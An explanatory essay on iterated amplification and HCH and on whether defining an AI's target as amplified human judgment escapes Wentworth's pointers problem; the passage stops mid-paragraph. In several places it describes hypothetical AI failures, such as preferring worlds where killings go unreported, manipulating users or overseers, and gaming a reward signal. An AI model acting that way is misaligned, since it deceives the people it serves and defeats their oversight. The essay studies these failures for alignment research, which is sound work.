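# Does defining an AI's target as amplified human judgment avoid the pointers problem?

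## HCH and the training loop meant to reach it

AI alignment is a field of research whose goal, as alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it on the podcast AXRP (2021), is that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". It has proved hard to write down what people want precisely enough to train a machine on it. Some proposals therefore define the target indirectly, as the answer that a person would give with help from a great many copies of themselves. The pointers problem is the difficulty of specifying what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to something that people care about but never observe directly. The indirect definition may avoid this problem, or the problem may come back in a new place.

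The idea dates from 2016, and researchers still work with it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification, the training method that goes with the idea, among the proposals for supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. The method depends on people being able to break tasks into useful parts, and the paper treats it as an open question which tasks allow this.

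### Hugh and his machine

Christiano first posted the definition in January 2016 and reposted it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh therefore gets the answer of a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without limit. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym and later criticised the scheme.

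In symbols, write H(Q, F) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can put further questions to some answerer F. HCH is then an answerer that satisfies, for every Q,

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

Mathematicians call such a thing a fixed point. Give Hugh HCH as his adviser, and the answers he produces are HCH's answers again.

Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for what he called "a human's enlightened judgment". People answer badly when they are rushed or don't understand the question well, so a sensible target for an AI is closer to what they would say after long and careful thought. His related essay *Implementing our considered judgment* imagines a function J that returns the right answer to any question. With J, one could build a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and then does that. HCH is a candidate for J. Christiano said it was the best precise specification he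 knew of, but that it had "plenty of problems".

One of those problems is in the equation itself. If Hugh passes every question on to the machine unchanged, the equation reduces to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which any set of answers satisfies. A commenter on the post raised a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of subquestions ends. He added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out. Another commenter described the obvious rule for Hugh, which is to answer whatever he can alone and otherwise ask only questions simpler than the one he was given.

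The definition also leaves open which human is copied and how long each copy may think. A questioner asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thought each. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of one person's time. Christiano guessed that it, or at least a somewhat strengthened version, might get from no calculus to general relativity, though he conceded that most people were less optimistic. The questioner doubted that anyone becomes fluent in calculus in a day.

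The term "HCH" is also used in two senses. Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, separates "weak" HCH, the process just described, from "strong" HCH, in which the copies can also talk to one another directly and share an external memory. Zhu reports that Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong version, while most other people mean the weak one. The weak version is enough for the argument about pointers.

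### A question two levels deep

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. A simplified version with made-up figures shows how consultation works.

Hugh receives the question "Should the town build tram design A or design B?" He could answer if he knew which design serves riders better and which costs less over thirty years, so he puts both questions to the machine. The copy of Hugh who gets the cost question needs more information too, so he asks four more questions: what each design costs to build, and what each costs to maintain per year. The copies at this second level find the answers in the planning documents without consulting anyone. Design A costs 400 million to build and 10 million a year to maintain, while design B costs 300 million to build and 15 million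 a year to maintain.

The copies now send their answers back up. The copy with the cost question works out 400 + 30 × 10 = 700 million for A and 300 + 30 × 15 = 750 million for B, and replies that A is cheaper by 50 million. The copy with the rider question replies that A and B are about equally good. Hugh, at the top, then answers "A".

Suppose instead that design B served a poor district that A missed. Hugh would then have to weigh that against 50 million, and he couldn't find the answer in a planning document. Christiano and colleagues stress that they have no external measure of a good answer, and that the objective is only implicit in how the human splits questions up and combines the answers. They hope that a model will pick up these value judgments while it learns to do the task.

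### The loop

The tram question needs seven Hughs. Harder questions would need millions or billions of them, all perfect duplicates, so nobody can run HCH. The training loop is an attempt to approach it with one human and a series of models:

1. Start with a human H and a model M_0 that answers at random.
2. Give H a question and let H put subquestions to copies of the current model, M_n. H reads the replies and writes an answer. The human and the copies together form the amplified answerer, Amp(H, M_n), and this step is amplification.
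3. Store the question with its final answer. These stored answers are the record.
4. Train a new model, M_(n+1), to give by itself the answers that Amp(H, M_n) gave. This step is distillation.
5. Put M_(n+1) in the place of M_n and return to step 2.

The loop learns the simplest parts of the tram question first. In the first round M_0 is useless, so H can answer only what H could answer alone, such as looking up a construction cost. M_1 learns to do these look-ups. In the second round H can compare total costs because M_1 supplies the four figures, and M_2 learns to make the comparison. In the third round H asks M_2 about costs and riders and chooses a design, and M_3 learns to name the design directly. If all goes well, M_n behaves roughly like a consultation n − 1 levels deep.

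In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) calls the version in which the model is trained only to imitate the amplified human "imitative amplification". If a model M imitated Amp(H, M) perfectly on every question, then M(Q) = H(Q, M) would hold for every Q, which is the equation that defines HCH. Hubinger notes in a footnote that the loop reaches HCH only with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Yudkowsky and Christiano disputed in 2018 how close to exact imitation a real model can come, and how close it needs to come.

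In the 2018 implementation, Christiano and colleagues store a full transcript of each consultation with H, including the subquestions and replies. They use these transcripts to train a second model to stand in for the human, which saves human time. The model that answers questions trains only on pairs of question and final answer. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition and that the finished model will generally not work through a problem in the same steps. They count this as a strength, since splitting a problem into independent pieces is often a slow way to solve it. Zhu goes further and says that no agent in the process ever thinks in a way that resembles HCH. The closest thing to it is the amplification step, where copies of a model do divide up a task.

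Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network and applying a shuffle of 64 items many times over. The shuffle problem is easy to split, because applying the shuffle 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. Models trained with the loop learned these tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The loop also needed far less outside help, calling on the expert who split up the questions between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

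But that expert was a short hand-written program, and its most basic queries always received correct answers. The paper states that the results don't address whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The results do show that the loop can be stable even though the model is learning from a target that keeps changing. They cannot show whether a model would stay faithful to a person's judgment, because no person took part in the experiment.

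Christiano also did not intend to rely on imitation alone. Zhu calls it a common misconception that his agenda just alternates between amplification and imitation. Imitation gets each new model started, but most of the assurance of alignment is supposed to come from rewarding the model for behaviour its overseer approves of, and from informed oversight, in which a stronger overseer gets some insight into the weaker model's reasoning. Zhu lists extracting that insight among the agenda's major open problems.

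### HCH, HCH^P and a prediction of HCH

Since people can't build HCH, Christiano's post also defines a version they can build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCH^P is "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P". P's predictions replace the perfect copies of Hugh.

Christiano warns that HCH^P is "totally different" from P's best guess at what HCH would say, and that HCH^P will generally make worse predictions but is easier to implement. To get P's best guess, one describes the ideal process to P and asks once for its output. P may use any information it has. In HCH^P, P has a narrower task that it repeats many times: predicting one person's reply to one question, given whatever the predictions one level down have supplied.

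The answers can differ on the tram question. Suppose P predicts every copy of Hugh correctly except one. P predicts that this copy would report a yearly maintenance cost of 12 million for design B, a typical figure for a line of that length. Hugh would have read the documents and found that the cost was 15 million.

| | Cost of A over 30 years (millions) | Cost of B over 30 years (millions) | Answer |
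|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | 400 + 30 × 10 = 700 | 300 + 30 × 15 = 750 | A |
| HCH^P | 400 + 30 × 10 = 700 | 300 + 30 × 12 = 660 | B |
| P's prediction of HCH | no sum required | no sum required | P's best guess, say A |

In the middle row, P makes no mistake at the top. The real Hugh would also have said "B" if told that B was cheaper by 40 million and that riders would hardly notice the difference. Anyone who checked P's top-level prediction against the real Hugh, given the same replies, would find no error. The error entered at the bottom, and every step above passed it on unchanged.

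In the last row, P might reach its answer without taking maintenance into account. It may have learned that careful reviews of tram projects tend to favour the design with lower running costs, and so predict that an enormous careful review would choose A. The prediction is right here, but it could as easily be wrong, and nobody would find out because no run of HCH exists to compare it with. HCH^P is easier to build because it can be run. A real person can consult the current model and write an answer, which can then be used for training.

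The loop aims at HCH^P but only approaches it. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, builds HCH^P up one level of prediction at a time and notes that the full version would take infinitely many rounds of training. Christiano hoped that HCH^P would be as capable as the predictor inside it and would still reflect the person's enlightened judgment. His intuition was that it is probably less capable than the predictor, and he found it unclear whether it would reflect that judgment. He also thought the two aims conflict, since a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable.

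### Latent variables, proxies and two kinds of alignment

The dispute over HCH uses a handful of technical terms, most of them borrowed from statistics and machine learning.

A latent variable is a quantity that a model of the world includes but nobody observes directly. Human preferences are the standard example. One approach to alignment infers people's preferences from their behavior. Christiano and colleagues object that this inference has no unique answer, because "we never observe the ground truth about human preferences". They offer amplification as a way around this problem.

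We define a counterfactual process by what would happen if it ran, whether or not it ever does. When a lawsuit settles out of court, for example, the verdict the jury would have reached is the output of a counterfactual process. HCH is also a counterfactual process, and for any hard question it never actually runs.

A proxy matches the intended target on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction. User ratings are easy to collect and may track long-term benefit to society quite well, until a system optimizes hard for ratings and starts manipulating users.

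A training objective is outer aligned if a model that performed perfectly on it would be trying to do what we want. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger gives maximizing the number of paperclips as an example of an objective that fails this test, and no amount of data makes it a good one.

A trained model is inner aligned if it pursues the training objective and not some other goal that fits the same data. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the distinction between inner and outer alignment, gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door is red during training, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects.

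Authors differ on how to distinguish inner from outer alignment. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "inner alignment" for models that internally search for ways to meet a goal of their own. John Wentworth, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that if training succeeded in optimizing its objective, any failure to carry over from training to deployment counts as an outer failure, which would include the red-door example. Alex Turner rejects the division as a strategy. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's 2023 summary of his essay *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems*, he holds that capturing what we want in an objective, and then getting an AI to care only about that objective, adds unnecessary difficulties. The looser definitions above are good enough for HCH because they separate two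 questions that call for different evidence.

The outer alignment question is whether HCH is a good target. Hubinger thinks the answer depends heavily on who the humans are and what policy they follow. He is somewhat reassured that the ideal tree contains only humans, but he grants that they could carry out a bad policy together, by accident or on purpose.

The inner question is what a model has learned when it matches the record. Suppose that in every stored case, the design the consultation chose also happened to have the lower yearly maintenance cost. A model that had learned only to pick the lower maintenance figure would match the record, and it would choose A on the tram question, as HCH does. But if the construction cost of design A rose from 400 to 600 million, the consultation would find that A costs 900 million and B costs 750 million, and would switch to B, while the model would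 still pick A.

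## The pointers problem and what counts as pointing

A model that always picks the tram design with the lower maintenance cost has learned the wrong thing from the record. Someone has to specify the right thing before the model can be trained on it, and in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth tries to explain why that is so hard. People care about things, such as other people's happiness, that exist primarily in their own picture of the world, and a machine with a different picture may have nothing that matches them. Wentworth called this the primary conceptual barrier to alignment, and Gunnar Zarncke still counts it among the open problems of value learning in *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (2026).

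### Caring about what nobody observes

Wentworth puts an idealized agent in the human's place, so that none of the trouble comes from human irrationality. The agent models the world as a causal graph, which is a set of variables X joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some of these variables, written X_a, are the agent's own actions. A utility function u(X) gives a score to every possible state of the variables, and the agent chooses the actions x_a that maximize

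E[u(X) | do(X_a = x_a)].

E stands for expectation, the average score over all the states the agent considers possible, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. The "do" means that the agent considers what would happen if it set its actions to x_a itself. This separates what an action causes from what it is evidence of. For example, seeing people carry umbrellas is evidence of rain, but picking up an umbrella doesn't make it rain.

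Most of the variables in X are latent. Human eyes take in light, and the brain infers the trees, cars and other people in its model of the world. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The utility function depends mostly on latent variables. When Hugh compares tram designs, he cares whether people in the poor district can get to work. He will never observe this directly, so he has to infer it from surveys and timetables.

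It is easy to confuse the agent's estimate of its utility, E[u(X)], with the utility itself, u(X), which the agent may never know. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out. In a later review of his post, Wentworth describes the case that led him to the idea. Suppose you pay a company to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If an engineer removes the plaque just before launch, you'll never know, but you would still want the engineer to leave it on.

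Some readers rejected this part of the argument. One wrote that he wants his friends to be happy, not merely to seem so, because a false impression would eventually be exposed. On his account, he values his own future estimates. The plaque is a good test of that view because the false impression is never exposed. Anyone who still objects to its removal cares about more than estimates. Another reader pointed out that people who say they value the happiness of distant strangers give very little money to improve it. That may show that they value it less than they claim, but it is poor evidence that they only want to believe the strangers are happy.

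### Three ways for the connection to fail

An AI that wants to help this agent should raise u(X), and it has its own model of the world for doing so. Wentworth lists several reasons why the agent's variables may be useless to the AI.

The AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the variable, and the world may not either. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. Other concepts, such as "tree", do correspond to something in the world. Trees occur all over the Earth, and examining one tells you a good deal about the next, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. Wentworth has since worked on the hypothesis that many human concepts are "natural abstractions" of this kind.

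The agent may never have computed the variable. An agent can maximize utility without calculating its utility, because it only has to compare options. Suppose u(X) is a sum of terms, f(X_1) + f(X_2) + … + f(X_n), one for each person in the world, and a decision affects only person 3. If one option makes f(X_3) equal to 5 and the other makes it 3, the agent should take the first, whatever the other terms add up to. Wentworth says he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never needs to think about it, because nothing he does affects that person in a way he can predict. He compares the human model to a computer program that generates parts of the world only when they are needed to answer a question. So an AI that could read all the agent's thoughts would still not find a value for the person in Mumbai.

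The agent's data may also fail to settle what the variable's value is. A smile and a fixed grin of pain can look the same, so two worlds that differ in how happy people are can produce identical observations. This makes it hard to learn values from behaviour, and a short derivation in the comments under the post shows how hard. Split X into observations O, actions A and latent variables L, and define a new utility function that leaves out the latent variables by averaging over them:

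u′(o, a) = E[u(o, a, L) | O = o, do(A = a)].

The average of u′ over the observations the agent expects equals its expected utility under u. So an agent with u′ makes the same choices as an agent with u, even though u′ depends only on what the agent sees and does.

For example, suppose an agent values a person's happiness at 10, thinks that 90 percent of smiling people are happy, and thinks that nobody is happy without smiling. A second agent values smiles at 9 and happiness at nothing. As long as their actions don't change that percentage, the two agents will make the same choices, and an AI watching them could not tell which one values happiness. But the AI may have options that neither agent had, such as a drug that fixes the face in a smile, which only the second agent would want it to use.

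The human's model may also be wrong. Engineers can improve the AI's model, but they have to work with the human's as it is. An AI that adopts the human's model will predict badly, but the things people value may not be defined in a better one.

Wentworth's statement of the pointers problem covers all of these cases. The problem is to determine which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and to define "correspond" in a way that lets someone turn the answer into an objective for an AI. The name comes from programming, where a pointer is data that gives the location of other data. To the agent, its latent variables feel like pointers to real objects, and the problem is to work out what, if anything, they point to.

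### The killings that stay out of the news

In the post's best-known example, an AI learns what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. The AI hasn't yet learned that this matters, so it doesn't try to include pictures of it, and the person ranks that world as high as the others. Occasionally a picture does show mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, and then the person ranks the world low. The AI learns that the person dislikes mass graves in the news, so it comes to prefer worlds in which the killings go unreported.

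In the model's terms, the AI has raised E[u(X)] by choosing worlds that the person will misjudge. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis assumes a real u(X) exists, since otherwise the estimate could not be wrong.

The obvious repair is for the AI to describe the actions open to it, instead of showing pictures, and ask the person to rank them. Wentworth replies that this would work for an ideal reasoner who had unlimited computing power, an accurate model of the world, and knowledge of where the AI's actions fitted into that model. A real person can't think through all the consequences of an action and may be mistaken about how the world works. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

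HCH is a version of this repair in which copies of Hugh think through the consequences. That deals with the shortage of processing power, at least if Hugh can divide the question into parts. It doesn't by itself correct a false belief that all the copies share. One copy might try to work out how many people would die in each country under each plan, but if the documents he can consult leave out the killings, he will report zero, and every Hugh above him will rely on his answer. Whether the copies can find such errors depends on what information they have and how much they can learn during the consultation.

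### Demski's five problems

Wentworth took the word "pointers" from Abram Demski's earlier writings. Conversations about the post persuaded Demski that readers were using one name for several problems, and Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates five. All five matter because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it hard. Demski takes the law to imply that an approximation of human values is almost never good enough.

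Demski begins with amplified values. Even a perfect model of how people judge options would not be a safe guide, since an AI that searched for the options people rate highest would find ones that merely look good. People can't evaluate everything they care about, so someone has to say what it would mean for them to evaluate it better. Demski lists HCH as one proposal for this, along with a few rivals. One of these is debate, which takes the amplified opinion to be the winning side of an idealized argument between AIs with human judges. He requires any such proposal to include both an abstract statement of what amplification means and a concrete method of achieving it. For iterated amplification, HCH is the abstract statement and the training loop is the method. On this reading, someone who has defined HCH has stated a target but still has to get a machine to aim at it.

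Wentworth's model suggests a slightly different task for amplification. People rarely or never evaluate their values as a whole. Instead, they compare actions that differ in a few respects, such as two tram designs. A commenter on Demski's post, using the example of the person in Mumbai, argued that amplification should let people compare actions that differ in more complicated ways. An AI that can change much of the world at once would require such comparisons.

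The problem of compressed pointers is how to give a system a small amount of information that leads it to learn human values. A system could aim to cooperate with people while knowing very little about them, and that goal might be far simpler to write down than everything people want. In machine learning, this means choosing a loss function, the formula used to score the system during training.

Identifiability is the question of whether the data could ever single out the right answer. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. A person who competently pursues good ends behaves just like one who pursues the opposite ends and gets everything backwards, so it is easy to infer the exact opposite of the person's values. Theorems in decision theory recover a unique utility function from an agent's choices, but they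 require an unrealistic number of choices. Leonard Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including nonsensical ones.

Demski takes Wentworth's main subject to be ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as real. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people can't understand the psychologists' account and want depression eliminated, while an AI understands all the symptoms and their connections but has no variable for depression. The AI could help a great deal if it knew what to help with. It should not try to convince people that depression has been cured, or fall back on the cruder human model and lose the advantage of its own.

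Wentworth suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case he would like the system to fail gracefully. He proposes that an AI should use models that people themselves judge to track the things they care about. For example, a person can believe that a psychiatrist with a long record of successful research judges depression better than they do, even if they can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. Demski requires that people have grounds to believe that the AI's estimate correlates with the truth. If the estimate only had to agree with their own, the AI could achieve this by fooling them.

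Several readers had found the original ghost example harmless, since an AI could ignore the happiness of ghosts that don't exist. Demski therefore gives a stronger version, in which people justify honesty, hard work and even the ban on killing relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep the old rules without the old reasons, give them up and live for pleasure, or try to work out which rules they would have come to hold anyway. They would not trust their first reaction and would want to think about it for a long time. A commenter answered that one can invent such minds but that real people are mostly not like this, because few of their values depend on any single belief, and they would go on protecting their families. That is a fair objection to the ghost example, but it doesn't apply to the depression example, where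 nobody has to give up a belief on which everything else depends.

The last of the five is manipulation. A system told to satisfy human values, but still unsure what they are, has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. Demski considers a system trained to do at each moment what HCH would tell it to, with no credit for later consequences. All of the planning, as well as the values, would then come from what HCH would answer. He sees one remaining loophole: the system might learn to manipulate the people in HCH if they reason about it in enough detail for its decisions to influence theirs. He doesn't insist that anyone should worry about this, and allows that designers might rule it out by assumption or with an extra safeguard.

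### Finding the variable and making the AI act on it

Demski's list does not settle where pointing ends, and commenters under Wentworth's post debated this at length. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, observed that a very capable AI would probably understand what people mean by their words, and what a wiser version of them would want the words to mean. He asked why this would not solve the problem.

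Wentworth answered that the AI also has to do what people mean. Suppose an AI is trained to maximize how often someone presses a button, and this person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person has in mind, it has no reason to avoid harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

Ngo accepted the example but called it a different problem. Wentworth had asked which variables in the AI's model correspond to the human's, and Ngo thought a few English sentences would be enough to identify them. He proposed the name "motivation problem" for the problem of getting the AI to care about those variables. This problem arises even when both sides agree completely about what exists, so it has nothing to do with ghosts. For example, a person could talk with an alien until they shared a precise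 concept of human happiness, and the alien might still not care about it at all.

Much of the dispute turned out to depend on the word "find". Wentworth meant that the humans have to find the variable. Even if the right variable exists somewhere inside the AI, the designers need to know which one it is, or have some other way to single it out, before they can build a training signal around it. Ngo replied that a pointer would then be a different thing for every kind of mind. An English phrase is enough for an alien that obeys every command it understands. An alien that learns from rewards needs labelled examples, and one that can only be changed by surgery needs somebody to identify the right cluster of neurons. A pointer in this sense sounded to Ngo like a complete alignment scheme.

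Wentworth thought an essential part of each case was that the phrase, the examples or the neurons must single out what people want and nothing else. He counted only that part as the pointers problem. He treated getting an AI to follow a specification once it has one as a separate problem, in which he included inner alignment.

Another commenter noticed that "the AI understands me" can mean two things. It can mean that the AI matches a person's concepts to its own so that both refer to the same things in the world. It can also mean that the AI is very good at predicting how the person will react to words, or at using words to produce a reaction. An AI of the second kind would know that Hugh will be pleased to read "design A serves riders well", but it might not know anything about how well design A serves riders.

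### Translation, reference and dependence

The exchange leaves "pointing" with three meanings, and people who disagree about whether HCH avoids the pointers problem may have different ones in mind.

Translation means finding a counterpart in the AI's model for a human concept. It fails for ghosts and is difficult for depression. For everyday concepts, it is now much easier than it looked in 2020. A later commenter pointed out that GPT-4 can identify which butter you mean when you ask someone to pass it.

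Reference means singling out the intended thing from others that fit the same description or examples. An AI could have one variable for how well the trams serve riders, another for how well Hugh thinks they do, and a third for the service quality reported in the planning documents. If all three match in every training case, the examples don't determine which one the designers meant.

Dependence means the AI's behaviour varies with the thing singled out. Ngo's alien has translated the concept of happiness and knows exactly what it refers to, but nothing the alien does depends on whether anyone is happy.

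These tasks look different when the target changes from the things people value to the answers HCH would give:

| Task | Target: what serves riders well | Target: HCH's answer about the trams |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The AI needs counterparts for "well served", "fair" and everything else that matters to people | Hugh and his copies apply these concepts, and the AI needs a counterpart for "what this consultation would answer" |
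| Reference | Riders' welfare must be kept apart from Hugh's opinion of it | The consultation's answer must be kept apart from whatever else matches the record |
| Dependence | The AI's choice must change when riders' welfare would | The AI's answer must change when the consultation's answer would, including on questions nobody has put to Hugh |

HCH removes most of the need to translate between Hugh's model and the AI's. If Hugh thinks of depression as a single condition, so do his copies, and the AI can report their conclusion without having its own variable for depression. The AI may need to know a lot about human concepts to predict that conclusion, but nobody has to write down how its model corresponds to Hugh's.

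Designers who choose HCH as the target still have to point the model at it. They can't train a model on the equation that defines HCH, so they train it on stored answers, which may also be consistent with things other than the consultation.

Pointing also requires dependence, and the model that looks only at maintenance costs fails that requirement. In a reply under Demski's post, a commenter argued that feedback on a system's outputs can never distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has modelled the process that gives the feedback. With HCH, the second possibility is less alarming than usual, because people work out the stored answers by consultation, and a model of how they do it is close to what the designers want. The two still differ, because the process that fills the record also includes typing errors, deadlines and anything in the current model's replies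 that misleads the human.

In Wentworth's narrow sense of the term, then, HCH could solve much of the pointers problem without helping to solve the motivation problem.

### Wentworth's exception for mimicry

Wentworth calls the pointers problem the main barrier to alignment, but writes that "the one major exception is pure human-mimicking AI". He thinks such an AI has "a mostly-unrelated set of problems", which come largely from the shortcomings of humans, especially groups of humans.

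He doesn't argue the point further, but a reason follows from his model. An AI that tries to satisfy Hugh's values has to evaluate u(X), or something close to it, so it needs to know what the inputs are. An AI that mimics Hugh has to write what Hugh would write, and his words can be observed and compared letter by letter with the AI's. If Hugh believes in ghosts, the AI will write like a believer in ghosts, and nobody has to decide what would make a ghost happy. The latent variables stay in Hugh's head and connecting them to the world is left to him, but the AI also inherits all his mistakes.

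Wentworth's post doesn't mention HCH, and it isn't obvious that the exception covers it. The training loop does imitate a real person who writes answers, though with a model's help. But HCH itself is a group that never meets to answer a hard question, so there are no answers to compare with the mimic's. Wentworth's remark about the shortcomings of groups also applies fully to HCH.

He has not explicitly withdrawn the exception. In 2022 he published a separate critique of human mimicry, about predictors that have to predict a human process that won't take place. In January 2025 he set out at length what he thinks the alignment problem is, again describing goals as functions of latent variables and calling the question of what kind of thing a goal is a central open one. He didn't discuss mimicry there, but he did warn that a sentence is not yet a goal. A person who asks a system to light a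 candle also wants it not to set fire to the house, and the sentence leaves that out. HCH's output would have the same gap. If Hugh's consultation returns the words "build design A" and a city engineer reads them, the engineer will know what they mean. If a machine carries them out, someone has to make sure that it builds what Hugh had in mind, and the machine again has to do the translation that HCH had left to people.

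## The argument that the difficulty is only relocated

HCH leaves it to Hugh to decide what his own concepts refer to, but designers still have to train a model that gives HCH's answers. Critics can argue that the pointers problem returns at this step. Their argument has five premises:

1. The AI's target is the answer that the consultation would give.
2. For almost every question, nobody ever runs the consultation.
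3. The training data are stored answers, and several different functions fit them.
4. To answer new questions well, the model must track the consultation and not the record.
5. Making sure that it does so is a pointers problem.

If all five are true, defining the target as HCH's answer has moved the pointers problem without solving it.

This reconstruction combines points from several authors, none of whom states the whole argument. The first two premises follow from what Christiano wrote about HCH, which he called an "inaccessible ideal" before defining versions that people could build, but he did not draw the argument's conclusion from them. Premise 3 is widely accepted in machine learning, and Hubinger accepts it for amplification when he concedes that finite training data gives no good guarantee of reaching HCH. In 2024, a commenter made the point in premise 4 about a similar proposal.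 Demski comes closest to premise 5. He thinks that even after solving the other difficulties, designers would still have the separate task of getting the AI to aim at what people would want of it. Wentworth defined the pointers problem, but his exception for AIs that purely mimic humans counts against the conclusion. Yudkowsky's 2018 criticisms concern how closely a model can imitate a person and don't mention pointers.

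### Whose answer, and how often he gives it

A defender of amplification can object to premise 1 that the model is trained to give the answer that one real person writes with the current model's help, not HCH's answer. This is why Christiano distinguished HCH^P from a prediction of HCH. Designers can observe the person's answer and compare it with the model's.

The objection is correct about the questions in the training set, but it doesn't help much with the others. Suppose a finished model answers a million questions a day and Hugh has time to answer a hundred of them. He answers one in 10,000, and for the other 9,999 the target is still what he would have said. Designers could choose Hugh's hundred questions at random, so that the model can't tell which answers he will check, but the answers he doesn't give remain counterfactual.

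Premise 1 also assumes that the consultation has a single answer. In a comment under Christiano's post, Rafael Harth treats HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the human and the time each copy has to think. He adds that the definition freezes time for each copy while it waits for replies. A real Hugh gets tired and forgets things while he waits. Designers can choose a rested Hugh with a full day per question as their target. But if they train on the answers of a tired Hugh with one hour, and the two Hughs agree on every stored question, the model can't learn from the record which Hugh they meant.

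### Ten wrong entries in ten thousand

A record can favour the wrong function. In a made-up example, Hugh answers 10,000 questions about whether to build design A or design B, and a computer form stores his choices. A fault resets the form to "A" whenever a session lasts more than an hour. Twenty sessions last that long, and in ten of them Hugh had chosen B, so ten stored answers differ from what he said.

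One candidate model predicts what Hugh said. Another predicts what the form stored, which is Hugh's choice for short sessions and "A" for long ones. A standard way to compare them is minimum description length, a formal version of Occam's razor. It favours the model with the smallest total number of bits needed to describe both the model and whatever it fails to predict. An outcome to which the model gave probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to describe.

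Give the model of Hugh the error rate that suits it best, 0.1 percent. Each of the 9,990 matching answers then costs about 0.00144 bits, which adds up to 14.4 bits. Each of the ten mismatches costs about 9.97 bits, which adds up to 99.7. The total is 10,000 times the entropy of a 0.1 percent event:

10,000 × [0.001 × log2(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log2(1/0.999)] ≈ 114 bits.

The model of the record predicts all 10,000 entries correctly, so it needs no extra bits to correct mismatches, but its own description is longer because it includes the rule about long sessions. Its total description is still the shorter one unless that rule takes more than 114 bits.

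The rule could fit in 114 bits, about 14 characters of ordinary computer text, because a good model of Hugh may already include a quantity for how long he takes over a question. The rule then only has to specify that quantity, a cutoff and an answer. If the model contains a million internal quantities, specifying one of them takes about 20 bits. With another 10 bits for the cutoff and 1 for the answer, the rule takes 31 bits, which leaves the model of the record ahead by 83 bits.

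This only happens because the errors have a pattern. If the ten errors were random, a model of the record would have to list them. There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to pick ten entries out of 10,000, so the list would take 111 bits, plus a few more to give the number of errors, and the model would save nothing.

Collecting more data from the same form puts the model of Hugh at a greater disadvantage. With a million answers and the same error rate, it needs about 11,400 bits to encode the mismatches, while the rule about long sessions still needs only 31. Cleaning the data helps. With a single mismatch in 10,000 answers, the model of Hugh needs about 15 bits, fewer than the rule, so it is preferred.

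If there are no mismatches, both models fit the data perfectly, and which one the learner chooses depends on its bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit equally well. A bias towards short descriptions would favour Hugh alone over Hugh plus a faulty form. But if the design with the lower yearly maintenance cost happened to win in all 10,000 cases, the same bias would favour "pick the lower maintenance cost" over any model of Hugh. Designers can rule out that shortcut by including cases in which it fails, but only if they think of the shortcut or include such cases by luck.

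Neural networks don't literally minimize description length, and nobody can state their biases exactly. A network might ignore ten odd entries in 10,000, or memorize them without finding the rule. The 114 bits measure how strongly the data favour the record, but don't predict what any particular network will learn.

### When the record cannot contain the right answer

An error in 0.1 percent of stored answers can make a much larger share of the finished model's answers unreliable. The model of the record has learned to answer "A" whenever a question would take Hugh more than an hour, which was true of only 20 of the 10,000 training questions. If people save the finished model for hard questions, and half of those would take Hugh more than an hour, it will answer "A" to half of their questions, however bad design A is.

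The gap between a person and a record can be much wider than this. In *Alignment* (2024), Oleg Trott proposed giving a language model, a system trained to predict text, a goal in plain English. The model should do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted it to do. Trott expected a smarter model to understand this instruction better and therefore be safer.

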